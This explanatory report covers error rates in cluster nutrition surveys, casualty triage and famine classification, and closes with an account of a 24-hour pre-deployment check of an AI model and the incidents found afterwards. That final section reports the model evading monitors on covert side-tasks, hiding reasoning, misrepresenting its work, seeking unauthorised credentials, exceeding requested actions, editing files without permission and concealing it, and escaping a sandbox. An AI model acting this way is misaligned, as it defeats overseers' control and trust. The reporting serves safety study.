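The binomial formula assumes that children are sampled independently, but children in the same cluster tend to be alike. Olives and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the Ethiopian test, simulated 10,000 surveys for each combination of design and similarity to measure how this affects the error rate. At ρ = 0.05, the 33 × 6 design missed 8.3% of districts at the 10% rate, up from 6.1% with independent children, and the 67 × 3 design missed 6.4%. At ρ = 0.25, well above the level expected for malnutrition, the figures were 16.3% and 9.7%. The design with smaller clusters missed fewer districts in both cases, as the design effect predicts.

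Similarity between clusters was far more harmful. With a correlation of only 0.05 between children, whether in the same village or different ones, both designs missed about 40% of the districts in need. Olives and colleagues think surveyors can assume there is no correlation between villages if they choose the villages at random. But random selection would not correct an error common to all the villages. If every team's scales read too high, for example, the whole sample would be biased in the same direction.

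They also worked out a better version of the sequential design. After 15 clusters of 3, for example, a team that has found no malnourished child stops and classifies the district as below 10%, and a team that has found six or more stops and flags it. Otherwise the team continues. On average, the simulated teams needed about 23 clusters when the true rate was 10% and 33 when it was 5%, instead of the full 67. They missed 9.5% of districts in need and wrongly flagged 16% of districts with a true rate of 5%. However, planners can't know in advance how many days the work will take.

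Later work builds clustering into the rule from the start. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* (Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues, 2013) replaces the binomial with a distribution that lets the true rate vary between clusters, and uses it to plan checks on community health workers' records in Rwanda. *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* (Hund, Bedrick and Pagano, 2015) compares several methods of this kind.

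### The 30-by-7 survey after disasters

CDC's *CASPER Community Assessment for Public Health Emergency Response* describes a small household survey that a health department can use to estimate needs quickly, after a disaster or at other times. Teams select 30 clusters, such as census blocks, with larger blocks more likely to be chosen, and interview 7 households in each. CDC reports the results as weighted percentages with 95% confidence intervals, which account for the two-stage sampling.

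At ρ = 0.05, the 210 households give about the same precision as 162 independently sampled ones. If half of them lack something they need, the margin of error is about ±8 percentage points. It grows to about ±11 points at ρ = 0.30, which is more realistic for a power cut that affects whole streets and spares others. Either margin is small enough for an emergency manager deciding how many generators to order. The survey would be much less useful for finding the one street where people are in danger, because the 30 clusters will probably not include it.

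### What it means to find nothing

Small surveys often turn up no cases at all of something serious. How common could it still be? If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a survey finds no cases among 200 children, the rate is probably below 1.5% (the exact formula gives 1.49%). If it finds none among 19 children, the bound is about 15%, so the rate could still be one child in seven. The rule holds for any repeated independent trials, including test runs of an AI model.

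The rule of three gives too low a bound if the trials are not independent. At an intracluster correlation (ρ) of 0.05, the 198 children in a 33 × 6 survey are equivalent to only 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1.5% to 1.9%. Surveyors can't estimate ρ from a survey that found no cases, so they have to take it from another source. The bound is also too low if interviewers fail to recognise some cases. If they miss half, the bound doubles.

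### When small samples mislead

Deaths are too rare for surveys of this size to measure mortality reliably. Agencies treat one death per 10,000 people per day as an alert and two as an emergency. In Fur Baranga, the 33 × 6 survey gave a rate of 0.67, based on about 12 deaths, with an interval from 0 to 1.93, just short of the emergency level. The 67 × 3 survey recorded about two deaths. Only the 30 × 30 survey, with a rate of 0.53 and an interval from 0.34 to 0.72, showed that the area was below the alert level. Deitchler and colleagues conclude that neither small design is fit for measuring mortality. They add that even the large design is disputed, because surveys in conflicts have had design effects of 11 or more, which would make a sample of 900 people only as precise as a simple random sample of about 80. Design effects that large make sense if armed men attack some villages and leave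 others alone.

Surveys can also be biased because teams can't reach some places. Suppose 80% of a district's children live in villages a team can visit, where 6% are malnourished, and 20% live behind a front line, where 30% are. The true rate is 10.8%, so the district needs help, but a 33 × 6 survey of the accessible villages has a 70% chance of indicating that it doesn't. A 30 × 30 survey of those villages would do more harm because it would give the same wrong answer with a narrower confidence interval. During the West African Ebola epidemic, quarantines and fear of infection made face-to-face surveys of food supplies extremely difficult in the affected communities. Elrha's *Final Report* describes how the World Food Programme turned to mobile technology instead. This can reach people whom teams can't visit, but it can still leave out those without phones.

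An outdated list of households or villages does similar damage, and it is harder to notice because the fieldwork goes smoothly. If a village has doubled in size since the census, each person in it has half the chance of selection they should have. People in a camp that formed last month have no chance, and in most emergencies they are among the worst off. No formula can correct for a missing camp, so the team has to find it, by asking local officials or looking at recent satellite images, and add it to the list before drawing the sample.

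## Casualty triage and its accepted error rates

A survey team can take a week to classify a district, but the first ambulance crew at a train crash has to classify each casualty in under a minute. The crew uses triage, which means sorting cases by urgency with a quick test so that the most urgent get scarce attention first. IASC asked only for "good enough" information, but trauma surgeons have set numerical values for acceptable error rates in triage.

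### How START sorts casualties

START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) was developed in Orange County, California, in the 1980s. In *Does START triage work?* (2009), Kahn, Schultz and Miller call it the de facto American standard for mass-casualty events. A responder makes up to four checks on each casualty.

1. **Walking.** The responder tells everyone who can walk to go to a marked spot. Those who do are green (minor).
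2. **Breathing.** If someone who stayed behind is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. A patient who still does not breathe is black (dead or beyond help), and one who starts again is red (immediate). Anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute is also red.
3. **Circulation.** A patient with no pulse at the wrist is red. The original version timed how quickly colour returned to a pressed fingernail, which works poorly in the cold.
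4. **Response.** A patient who cannot follow a simple instruction, such as "squeeze my hand", is red. Everyone still left is yellow (delayed).

Responders stop at the first check that determines the patient's category, and treat only a blocked airway or heavy bleeding. They would normally try to resuscitate a patient who was not breathing, but during triage they move on because others could die in the meantime.

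Responders have to repeat triage because patients' conditions can change. A woman with a broken thigh who breathes 24 times a minute, has a pulse and squeezes the responder's hand is tagged yellow. If she loses blood for an hour and her breathing rises to 34, she should be retagged red. *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (Frykberg, 2002) recommends a second triage site, away from the scene, to screen people again before they reach a hospital.

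The checks are quick. In *Use of SALT triage in a simulated mass casualty incident*, trainees using SALT, an alternative method, took an average of 28 seconds per casualty.

### The accepted rates, and what they are rates of

Under-triage is a false negative, in which a severely injured patient gets a low priority or goes to a hospital without a trauma centre. Over-triage is a false positive, in which a patient with minor injuries takes up a place meant for the severely injured.

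People usually quote limits of about 5% for under-triage and 25% to 35% for over-triage, and credit them to the American College of Surgeons, which inspects American trauma centres. The College's *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) did set a goal of less than 5% under-triage. For over-triage, *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* (2025) reports that the College considers up to 35% potentially acceptable, but that there is no universal agreement. Frykberg put the over-triage rate that trauma centres accept in normal times at 50%. The current edition of *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022, revised July 2025) requires every trauma centre to review both rates but sets no limit for either. The usual figures are therefore better read as long-standing targets than as a current rule.

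Error rates also depend heavily on the denominator. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) followed 281,268 injured adults in Ontario, Canada, between 2009 and 2020. Its counts give two rates for each type of error.

| Error | Share measured | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | Severely injured patients who went to an ordinary hospital | 23,597 of 37,174 | 63.5% |
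| Under-triage | Patients at ordinary hospitals who were severely injured | 23,597 of 227,398 | 10.4% |
| Over-triage | Patients with minor injuries who went to a trauma centre | 28,494 of 232,295 | 12.3% |
| Over-triage | Patients at trauma centres who had minor injuries | 28,494 of 53,870 | 52.9% |

*Calculating trauma triage precision* defines under-triage as in the first row. The College's 2014 manual uses the formula in the second row, and applies it to hospitals deciding whether to call out the full trauma team. By one method, Ontario misses more than half of its severely injured patients, and by the other, its under-triage rate is only about twice the 5% goal. For over-triage, the paper and the manual both use the formula in the fourth row. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* explains that a Norwegian hospital did the same because it treats about 3,400 people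 with minor injuries a year, and including all of them in the calculation would have made its false alarms look rare.

Few services come close to the targets. According to the Taipei study, no trauma system that covers all hospitals in its region meets either the College's 5% limit on under-triage or a Dutch limit of 10% while keeping over-triage acceptable. In Ontario, new triage rules in 2015 immediately cut under-triage by 15.2%, but it then rose by 2.4% a year. Distance explains part of the gap, since nearly a fifth of the population lives more than an hour from a trauma centre.

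### Why a miss counts for more than a false alarm

The College prioritizes reducing under-triage because delayed treatment can kill or disable a patient. Over-triage does the patient little medical harm and mainly uses up hospital money and effort.

This difference determines how cautious a crew should be. Let a miss do R times as much harm as a false alarm, and let p be the chance that a particular patient is severely injured. Sending the patient to a trauma centre causes an expected harm of 1 − p, and not sending them causes pR. The crew should therefore send the patient whenever

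pR > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(1 + R)

If missing a severe injury is 19 times as bad as sending a patient to a trauma center unnecessarily, the crew should send anyone with more than a 5% chance of severe injury. Many of those patients will have only a 10% or 20% chance, and most of them will turn out not to be severely injured. This rule should therefore produce a high over-triage rate, and a service with hardly any false alarms is probably missing severely injured patients.

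The calculation assumes that a false alarm always does the same harm. That is reasonable on a normal day, when the trauma centre has a free bed. After a bombing, the centre may be full, and a patient with minor injuries can then delay treatment for someone who is dying. The College's 2014 manual therefore makes an exception for disasters and recommends keeping over-triage to a minimum.

Suppose 12 critically injured people arrive at a hospital that can treat four patients at a time, for half an hour each. Other patients arrive with red tags they did not need. The staff cannot tell the two groups apart, so they treat everyone in random order.

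| Over-triage | Patients with red tags | Average wait of a critically injured patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 30 minutes |
| 25% | 16 | 45 minutes |
| 50% | 24 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 80% | 60 | 3 hours 30 minutes |

If 12 red tags are correct, the total number of red tags is 12 divided by the share that are correct. As that share falls, the queue grows slowly at first and then very fast. Real hospitals examine patients again at the door, which shortens the wait. The same arithmetic applies wherever a quick test sends cases to a small group of specialists, including the experts who run AISI's slow manual tests of AI models.

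### The bombing studies

In *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*, Frykberg and Tepas (1988) reviewed published accounts of 220 bombings with 3,357 casualties. On average, 59% of the survivors whom responders sent to hospital or evacuated were not critically injured (over-triage), while 0.05% of those they left out were. In the major incidents, the death rate among the critically injured rose with over-triage, which statistically accounted for about 85% of the variation in that rate (r² = 0.845).

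Frykberg returned to the question in 2002 with ten bombings or groups of bombings, from a mess hall in Vietnam in 1969 to Oklahoma City in 1995. Of the 1,880 survivors, 294 were critically injured, and 37 of those died. Over-triage ranged from 8% to 80%, and the death rate among the critically injured from 0% to 37%. The two rates had a correlation of 0.92, which when squared almost exactly matches the earlier r². This is unsurprising because eight of the ten entries predate the 1988 paper, which makes the second analysis more an update than an independent confirmation.

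The correlation of 0.92 is weaker evidence than it looks because the numbers behind it are tiny. Three of the ten death rates are each based on a single death. At the Old Bailey in London in 1973, one of four critically injured survivors died, so the death rate was 25%, but it would have been zero if that person had lived.

Location could explain some of the pattern. Beirut in 1983 had the highest over-triage and death rates of the ten entries. There was no large civilian hospital system there, so the military had to evacuate survivors over long distances whether or not they were critically injured. Six of the seven who later died had waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment. Frykberg acknowledges that remoteness raises both rates. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the correlation is still about 0.90 among the eight entries other than Beirut and Vietnam.

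A more awkward problem is that both rates depend on how many patients are counted as critically injured. Suppose 40 survivors are evacuated, doctors classify 20 of them as critical, and 4 of those 20 die. Over-triage is 50% and the death rate among critical patients is 20%. If stricter doctors classify only 10 of the same 40 as critical, including the 4 who die, over-triage rises to 75% and the death rate to 40%, although nobody's treatment has changed. Differences like this between hospitals would produce a correlation between the two rates even if over-triage were harmless.

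Frykberg writes that the data confirm that over-triage can cause deaths. The data fit this claim, and the mechanism is believable, but ten data points of this quality cannot establish how large the effect is. In a computer simulation by Hirshberg and colleagues, which Frykberg cites, outcomes did not improve when over-triage fell from 50% to 25%. In the queue above, that reduction saves half an hour on average, while a reduction from 80% to 50% saves more than two hours, so the danger is probably mostly at higher rates of over-triage.

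### START after a train crash

On 23 April 2002, a freight train hit a commuter train carrying 262 people in Orange County, where the START triage method began. Kahn and colleagues compared the triage tags paramedics assigned at the scene with the hospital records of 148 patients. They wanted START to be at least 90% sensitive and 90% specific in every category.

They defined the correct answers before looking at the results. The correct category was red for patients who needed a life-saving measure, such as a blood transfusion or help with breathing, within six hours of arrival. It was yellow for other patients who stayed in hospital for at least 24 hours, and green for the rest.

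| Tag at the scene | Should have been red | Should have been yellow | Should have been green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Yellow | 0 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Green | 0 | 3 | 55 | 58 |

The paramedics sorted 66 patients correctly, gave 79 too high a priority and gave 3 too low a priority. No category met the 90% standard on both measures. Over-triage among the red-tagged patients was 91% (20 of 22) by the College's formula.

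None of the three patients whom paramedics wrongly tagged green needed intensive treatment, though one had a spinal cord injury. Both patients who needed a red tag got one, but one died on arrival and the other about six weeks later. Two cases are too few to show that START reliably finds the critically injured, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 16% to 100%.

Patients with red tags reached hospital after a median of 1.3 hours, compared with 2.3 or 2.4 for the others, so the sorting sped up their transport. The over-triage probably did little harm, because the casualties went to 13 hospitals.

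Some of the errors came from how paramedics applied START, not from START itself. They tagged at least seven patients yellow or red who had been walking at the scene and should have been tagged green. Crews also seem to have treated people strapped to backboards as unable to walk. Conditions were otherwise unusually good, because crews and volunteers had already gathered for a countywide disaster drill due to start an hour later within two miles of the crash.

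### Disputed outcomes and misleading drills

*Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* (2022) summarises a study of 100 injured patients that found the opposite pattern, with START placing 12% of them too high and 33% too low. But the researchers counted a patient as red if they needed an intervention within 12 hours of arrival, a much wider definition than Kahn's. Under a wider definition, more patients should be red, so a test will miss more of them. Neither definition is obviously wrong, and whether START looks too cautious or too lax depends largely on which one is used.

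Hospitals have the same problem with the Injury Severity Score, which adds up injuries across the body. Many studies count a score of 16 or more as a severe injury. Kahn and colleagues rejected it for their purpose because nobody could say what a patient with 16 needs that a patient with 15 does not. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* (2024) reports an under-triage rate of more than 60% by this standard but disputes that figure. High-scoring patients who had only a consultation differed considerably from those for whom the hospital called the trauma team, so many of the apparent misses may have been sound decisions.

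START is better at ranking patients than at labelling them. Among pairs of train crash patients with different outcomes, the one who was worse off had the more urgent tag 81% of the time. *Management of mass casualty incidents* (2025) cites studies of several hundred thousand ordinary trauma patients in which START scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on a similar measure for predicting death, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity* applied START afterwards to the records of 105 earthquake victims in Taiwan and reported a weaker score, 0.71, for predicting who could go home. Of the 20 who could not, START wrongly marked 9 as likely to be discharged.

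Triage looks more accurate in drills. Responders at a New York exercise got about 78% of START categories right without a refresher course, according to Kahn and colleagues, and the SALT trainees got 81%. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* (2022) describes a trial in Qatar, using written and computer-based cases, in which the trained group was 90% accurate and the control group 70%. Accuracy at the train crash was 45%. Drill organisers write the symptoms and decide the correct category in advance, so drills mostly measure whether people can follow the rule. A crash also tests whether the rule identifies the patients who are in danger, so a crew can apply START perfectly and still misclassify patients.

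## Famine classification when access is limited

Analysts who have to decide whether a region is in famine often can't get in, because the fighting that causes the hunger also keeps surveyors out. They use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a scale and set of rules that originated in Somalia in 2004. According to a fact sheet by IPC (2024), analysts now apply it in more than 30 countries. The rules allow analysts to make a finding from weak evidence if they label the evidence as weak.

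### How analysts reach a verdict

Analysts first sort households into five phases.

| Phase | Name | Typical household |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None/minimal | Meets its needs without unusual measures |
| 2 | Stressed | Has just enough food but cannot afford some other essentials |
| 3 | Crisis | Goes short of food, or sells what it needs to earn a living |
| 4 | Emergency | Has large food gaps, or avoids them only by emergency measures |
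| 5 | Catastrophe | Has an extreme lack of food and no way left to cope |

The whole area then gets the most severe phase that at least 20% of its people have reached. If 12% of households are in Phase 5 and another 30% are in Phase 4, the area is in Phase 4.

An area is in famine only if it passes three thresholds:

- **Food:** at least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food.
- **Malnutrition:** at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, three times the level that marked a district in need in the Ethiopian surveys.
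- **Deaths:** at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease. Deaths from violence don't count.

Analysts from the government, UN agencies and charities compare surveys, food prices, harvests and aid deliveries. They score each piece of evidence for its method and age, then agree on the phase that best fits all of it, without using a formula. The IPC calls this convergence of evidence. The evidence often conflicts. In an example from the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), 18% of households report hunger at the Phase 5 level, while the death rate indicates Phase 4 and child malnutrition indicates only Phase 2 or 3.

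Every famine finding then goes to the Famine Review Committee, as FEWS NET (2024) explains. FEWS NET, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, is an IPC partner that also produces its own analyses. The committee consists of outside specialists who took no part in the original analysis. They examine the evidence, including the raw data, and judge whether the finding is plausible. They also step in when analysts cannot agree, or when the IPC's central office or a partner asks. Their independence has limits, since the central office convenes and chairs the committee and helps prepare the evidence. The committee publishes its conclusion but leaves any formal declaration of famine to governments and UN leaders.

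### Solid and reasonable evidence

Since 2019, the IPC has had a second famine classification for places with limited data. It first called this "Famine Likely" and later renamed it "famine with reasonable evidence". According to IPC slides, both classifications describe equally severe conditions and differ only in how confident the analysts are.

| | Solid evidence | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
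| Thresholds | Clear evidence on all three | Clear evidence on two, and a judgement that the area has probably passed the third |
| Child malnutrition | Weight for height (30%) | Weight for height (30%) or upper-arm circumference (15%) |
| Deaths | Representative surveys | Surveys, hospital records, civil registers or community monitoring |
| Supporting evidence | At least four other pieces | At least four other pieces |

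The rules are looser where surveyors can't enter. WFP's *New guidelines enhance food insecurity and malnutrition analysis* says they can collect data at key access points instead. According to The Hans India's *New global benchmark for famine declarations*, these include camps, health centres, food distribution points and places where people arrive from the closed area. Analysts may use such data even for a finding with solid evidence. But people who escape a besieged town are not a random sample of those inside. The town would look better off than it is if the weakest people couldn't leave, or worse off if people from the worst-hit streets left first.

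For a finding with reasonable evidence, analysts can also infer how many households lack food. They must use at least two of three methods: adapting local indicators, extrapolating from similar places or earlier periods, and reasoning from causes such as a failed harvest. If the evidence is still insufficient, they can ask the committee to consider a finding based on indirect or less reliable evidence.

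Analysts can also miss a famine in one part of a large area if they classify the area as a whole. According to IPC's (2020) review of South Sudan, analysts can classify any group of at least 10,000 people if they have the minimum evidence. The country's analysts had classified Pibor County as a whole, but the committee examined its western part separately and concluded that famine was likely there.

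The grades improve on IASC's "good enough" because readers can see which kinds of evidence a finding needed. But they don't give an error rate. Two analysts could agree on "reasonable evidence" while one thinks famine is 60% likely and the other 95%.

### Classifications, projections and risks

A current classification describes conditions during a stated period, while a projection describes what analysts expect in the most likely scenario. For a projection, analysts must state their assumptions and support them with at least four pieces of evidence about trends, and the underlying data can be at most 12 months old when the projection ends. They can count future aid only if agencies have planned and funded it and it will probably reach the most vulnerable people. An area can be below the famine thresholds today and still have a famine projection.

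The IPC also issues statements that an area is at risk of famine. These are not classifications, but describe a realistic scenario worse than the one analysts expect. Suppose a town is in Phase 4 and gets its food by a single road. If analysts expect the road to stay open, they may project Phase 4 and add that there is a risk of famine if it closes. If they expect it to close, they may project famine. Analysts could reach either conclusion from the same hunger data, depending only on what they think will happen to the road.

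### How the findings on Gaza changed

The committee reviewed Gaza five times between December 2023 and August 2025. The table also includes an alert and an analysis that came between reviews.

| Date | Finding | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Risk of famine | First review |
| 18 March 2024 | Famine projected in the north by May | More people in Phase 5 |
| 4 June 2024 | No endorsement of FEWS NET's finding of famine in April | Different reading of the evidence |
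| 25 June 2024 | Phase 4, with a risk of famine | More food and a new analysis |
| November 2024 | Alert of imminent famine in the north | Judgement without additional data |
| May 2025 | 22% of people projected in Phase 5 | Renewed war and a halt to food deliveries |
| 22 August 2025 | Famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate | Worse conditions and new data |

The World Peace Foundation (2025) lists 17% of Gaza's people in Phase 5 in the first review and 30% in the second. In the second review, published on 18 March (IPC, 2024), the committee projected famine in the north. UK Lawyers for Israel (2024), a critic of the famine reports, gives the expected period as mid-March to May.

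FEWS NET then concluded that famine had possibly begun in northern Gaza in April. The committee found this analysis implausible, which IPC (2024) attributes to uncertainty and a lack of convergence in the evidence. Both judgements covered the same month, so a change in conditions can't explain the difference. Part of the dispute was about how much food had arrived. The Jerusalem Post reports that FEWS NET left out 38% to 49% of food deliveries.

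*Expert Panel Rejects Claims of Famine in Northern Gaza* (2024), a brief from the American think tank FDD, has a title that goes further than the committee did. The committee had said it could not determine whether the north had passed the famine thresholds in April. In the UN-hosted version of its review, it also asked for a chance to run field surveys there (IPC (2024)).

By late June, the March projection had not come true. IPC (2024) explains that the amount of food entering the north had steadily increased, contrary to the projection's assumptions. Analysts now put all of Gaza in Phase 4, and the share of people in Phase 5 had fallen to 15%. IPC (2024) found that the evidence did not indicate famine.

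Food consumption improved again during a ceasefire from January to March 2025. But no food entered Gaza between 2 March and 19 May, and fighting resumed on 18 March. After another alert in late July, analysts began a new assessment, which the committee then reviewed.

IPC's *Famine Review Committee* (2025) concluded that Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, was in famine with reasonable evidence. It put Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis, further south, in Phase 4 and projected famine there by the end of September. According to Food Security Cluster's *Famine confirmed in Gaza Strip* (2025), more than half a million people across the territory were in Phase 5. The classification covers conditions only up to 15 August, and the projection only up to 30 September.

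The committee did not classify North Gaza, although it thought conditions there were similar or worse. Interviewers had reached only 94 households by phone, 28% of which reported very severe hunger. A sample that small has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the true share could have been just below the 20% threshold or well above it. There was also too little evidence to classify malnutrition. By leaving the area unclassified, the committee avoided presenting missing data as good news. AI testers could do the same by reporting an ability they had no time to test as "not assessed".

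### The case that famine findings come too late

The IPC concedes in its fact sheet that action after a famine declaration is late, because many people will already have died. Michigan Public's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025) likewise notes that many people may be starving well before an area passes all three thresholds required for a declaration. In a district of 500,000 people, hunger and disease could kill 90 people a day for three months, over 8,000 in total, without reaching the threshold for deaths.

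The review also takes time. The committee started work on Gaza on 4 August 2025 and published on 22 August. Acute malnutrition among children in Gaza Governorate had been doubling about every four weeks. At that rate, it would have risen by more than half during those 18 days. The committee partly made up for the delay by considering data that arrived after the original analysis ended.

The IPC's position is that nobody should wait for a famine finding before acting. In its manual, it treats Phase 4 as a critical need for action to save lives, and it tells analysts to highlight households in Phase 5 even when the area is not in famine. Its projections and risk statements are also meant as warnings. This is a good answer to the charge that the IPC stays silent until people are dying, but the earlier warnings help only if governments and donors act on them.

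Early warnings can also be wrong, but it is hard to judge them afterwards. The March 2024 projection may have helped prevent the famine it predicted by getting more food into the north, though a critic could call it a false alarm. The committee wrote in 2025 that earlier reviews and alerts had repeatedly led to partial, temporary relaxations of restrictions. The increase in deliveries is consistent with the warning having had this effect but doesn't prove it.

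### The case that the measures are weak

The opposite criticism is that the committee found famine in August 2025 without the measurements its own definition requires. The evidence in Gaza Governorate was much stronger for food than for malnutrition, and weakest for deaths.

The main evidence on food was a July telephone survey of 504 households in the governorate, 36% of which reported very severe hunger. Allowing for random error alone, the true share was between about 32% and 40%, well above the 20% threshold. The survey could still have overstated hunger if hungrier families were more willing to answer, or if families exaggerated in the hope of aid. The committee also used Israeli figures that cover commercial deliveries and airdrops as well as humanitarian aid, which avoided the omission that critics found in FEWS NET's analysis. By those figures, Gaza's three-month average food supply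 had been below the minimum it needed since April.

Nobody had carried out a representative malnutrition survey, but health workers had measured children's upper arms at clinics, feeding programmes and vaccination sessions. By this measure, just over 15% of the children in Gaza Governorate were acutely malnourished, about half the 30% threshold in the standard definition of famine. IPC replies that its manual has included the 15% threshold for arm measurements since 2019, and that analysts used arm measurements for famine findings in South Sudan and Sudan. Earlier surveys in the Middle East typically found 1.9 times as many malnourished children by weight for height as by arm measurement. At that ratio, 15% by arm measurement corresponds to about 29% by weight for height.

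However, nobody knew the ratio in Gaza. If it had been 1.3, 15% would have corresponded to only about 20%. The IPC says that a figure above 15% is not enough to distinguish Phase 4 from Phase 5 without other evidence. The children were also not a random sample. Many were already receiving nutritional products, so the committee thought the figures were probably too low, though clinics may also attract sicker children. Because malnutrition was doubling every four weeks, even with a ratio of 1.3 it would have reached 30% only about two and a half weeks later.

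The evidence on deaths is the easiest to dispute. Gaza Governorate had about 45% of the territory's 2.1 million people, so the threshold there was roughly 190 deaths a day. In mid-August, the Gaza health ministry reported about six deaths a day from malnutrition in the whole territory. The threshold also covers deaths from disease that malnutrition made fatal, so the two figures are not quite comparable. The committee argued that the ministry's count also missed people who died at home and wounded people who died because they were too malnourished to heal.

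Those omissions are plausible where half the hospitals had closed, but they would have to account for a gap of about thirtyfold. The committee inferred that deaths had passed the threshold without estimating the rate. Its rules allow this when there is clear evidence for the other two thresholds, so the dispute over arm measurements also affects the finding on deaths. The committee asked for safe access to collect representative data on deaths, health and nutrition.

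## Anthropic's 24-hour check before internal use

In February 2026, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 24 hours to decide whether their colleagues could start using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as an agent. They could run any test they liked on the model, whereas the analysts who assessed famine in Gaza had weeks but could collect little data on the ground.

An agent carries out long tasks with little supervision. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model writes software, runs commands and edits files. In the tool's auto mode, a classifier checks most of these actions in place of the user. If an agent inside Anthropic does something harmful, it harms the company's own systems.

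Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model on 7 April, describes the check. Before Mythos Preview, staff could use a new version of a model as soon as tests during its training suggested it was ready. But early results indicated that Mythos Preview would be far more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. For the first time, the company kept a model out of its agentic tools until a separate team had examined it. The model passed, and staff got access on 24 February.

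### A dozen lines of testing in one day

During the 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the model. Specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), interpretability (what happens inside it) and security ran roughly a dozen quick lines of testing in parallel. They included:

- an automated audit, in which another AI model plays the user in many invented situations and looks for bad behaviour
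- the same audit with the model's evaluation awareness suppressed
- tests of its ability to get past safeguards, for instance by doing a hidden second task without alerting a monitor
- checks for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities
- measurements of how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down
- a replay of a week of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents, with a monitor reviewing what the new model did
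- a review of its recent behaviour in training
- improvised attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys

The team combined the findings into a single recommendation, and research leaders reviewed it before they lifted the block. Anthropic calls the exercise a "coarse go/no-go check", but in its account it does not describe any result that would have meant no-go, or state how large a chance of missing something the team was willing to accept. Trauma surgeons do discuss such a limit, and disagree about whether it should be 5% or 10%.

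### What the check found

The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that the model would pursue consistently across situations. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about malicious instructions the testers had planted in its set-up. The testers recommended going ahead with internal use.

The check also raised three concerns. The model was better than its predecessor at completing covert side-tasks without a monitor flagging them. It could do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing. It also sometimes misrepresented its work, by claiming steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew to be wrong. All three concerns came up again in the full assessment six weeks later.

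### What it missed

The worst behaviour appeared only after staff started using Mythos Preview, and Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents. Early versions searched running programs for passwords and other credentials they had not been given. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it stopped all users' similar evaluations, despite a warning to be careful. Another put internal code on a public website while preparing it for a colleague. One found a way to edit files without permission and then kept the changes out of the project's history.

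In a behavioural test, a simulated user told the model to try to break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) and contact the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

Nearly all of the incidents, including the worst, involved versions earlier than the one Anthropic gave to outside partners in April. The company adjusted its training several times in response to the incidents. It admits that it did not know how risky the model was when it first let staff use it, but it still considers the check worthwhile.

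The public learned of all this on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. The online essay *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that this was probably too late under the company's own policy, which called for a published risk discussion within 30 days of some internal deployments.

### How often monitoring caught it

Anthropic monitors most internal use with an automated system that reads transcripts afterwards. The table gives the system's figures as shares of completions (single responses by the model). The second column comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June.

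| Behaviour | Mythos Preview, mostly early versions | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round a restriction to finish a task | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% | No separate figure |
| Treating instructions as permission for more than they allowed | No separate figure | Under 0.01% |
| Inventing information relevant to security | No separate figure | Under 0.01% |
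| Writing a workaround that deletes itself afterwards | No separate figure | Under 0.001% |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% | No separate figure |
| Putting confidential material on pages outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% | No separate figure |

These rates look tiny partly because they are measured per response, and a long task can take hundreds of responses. If each of 500 responses had an independent 0.01% chance of including a bypass attempt, about one task in 20 would include at least one. In practice the attempts cluster, much as malnutrition clusters in villages. Anthropic found them most often when the model lacked access it needed for the task or when a fault had blocked it.

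The figures also count only what the monitor flagged. When the company later tested a newer version of the monitor on a serious incident, that version caught very little, for reasons explained below.

Some warning signs had already appeared during training. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across training and found that the model tried to get round network restrictions to reach the internet in about 0.05% of episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2%, it gained more access within its test environment than intended. In a sample of 300,000, those rates would mean about 150 attempts to reach the internet and 600 cases of extra access. The company says it saw loosely similar behaviour at the time and was concerned, but could not tell whether the behaviour would carry over to real work.

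### Why a day was not enough

Anthropic gives three reasons why the check failed to put enough pressure on the model in long tasks, where the worst behaviour later appeared.

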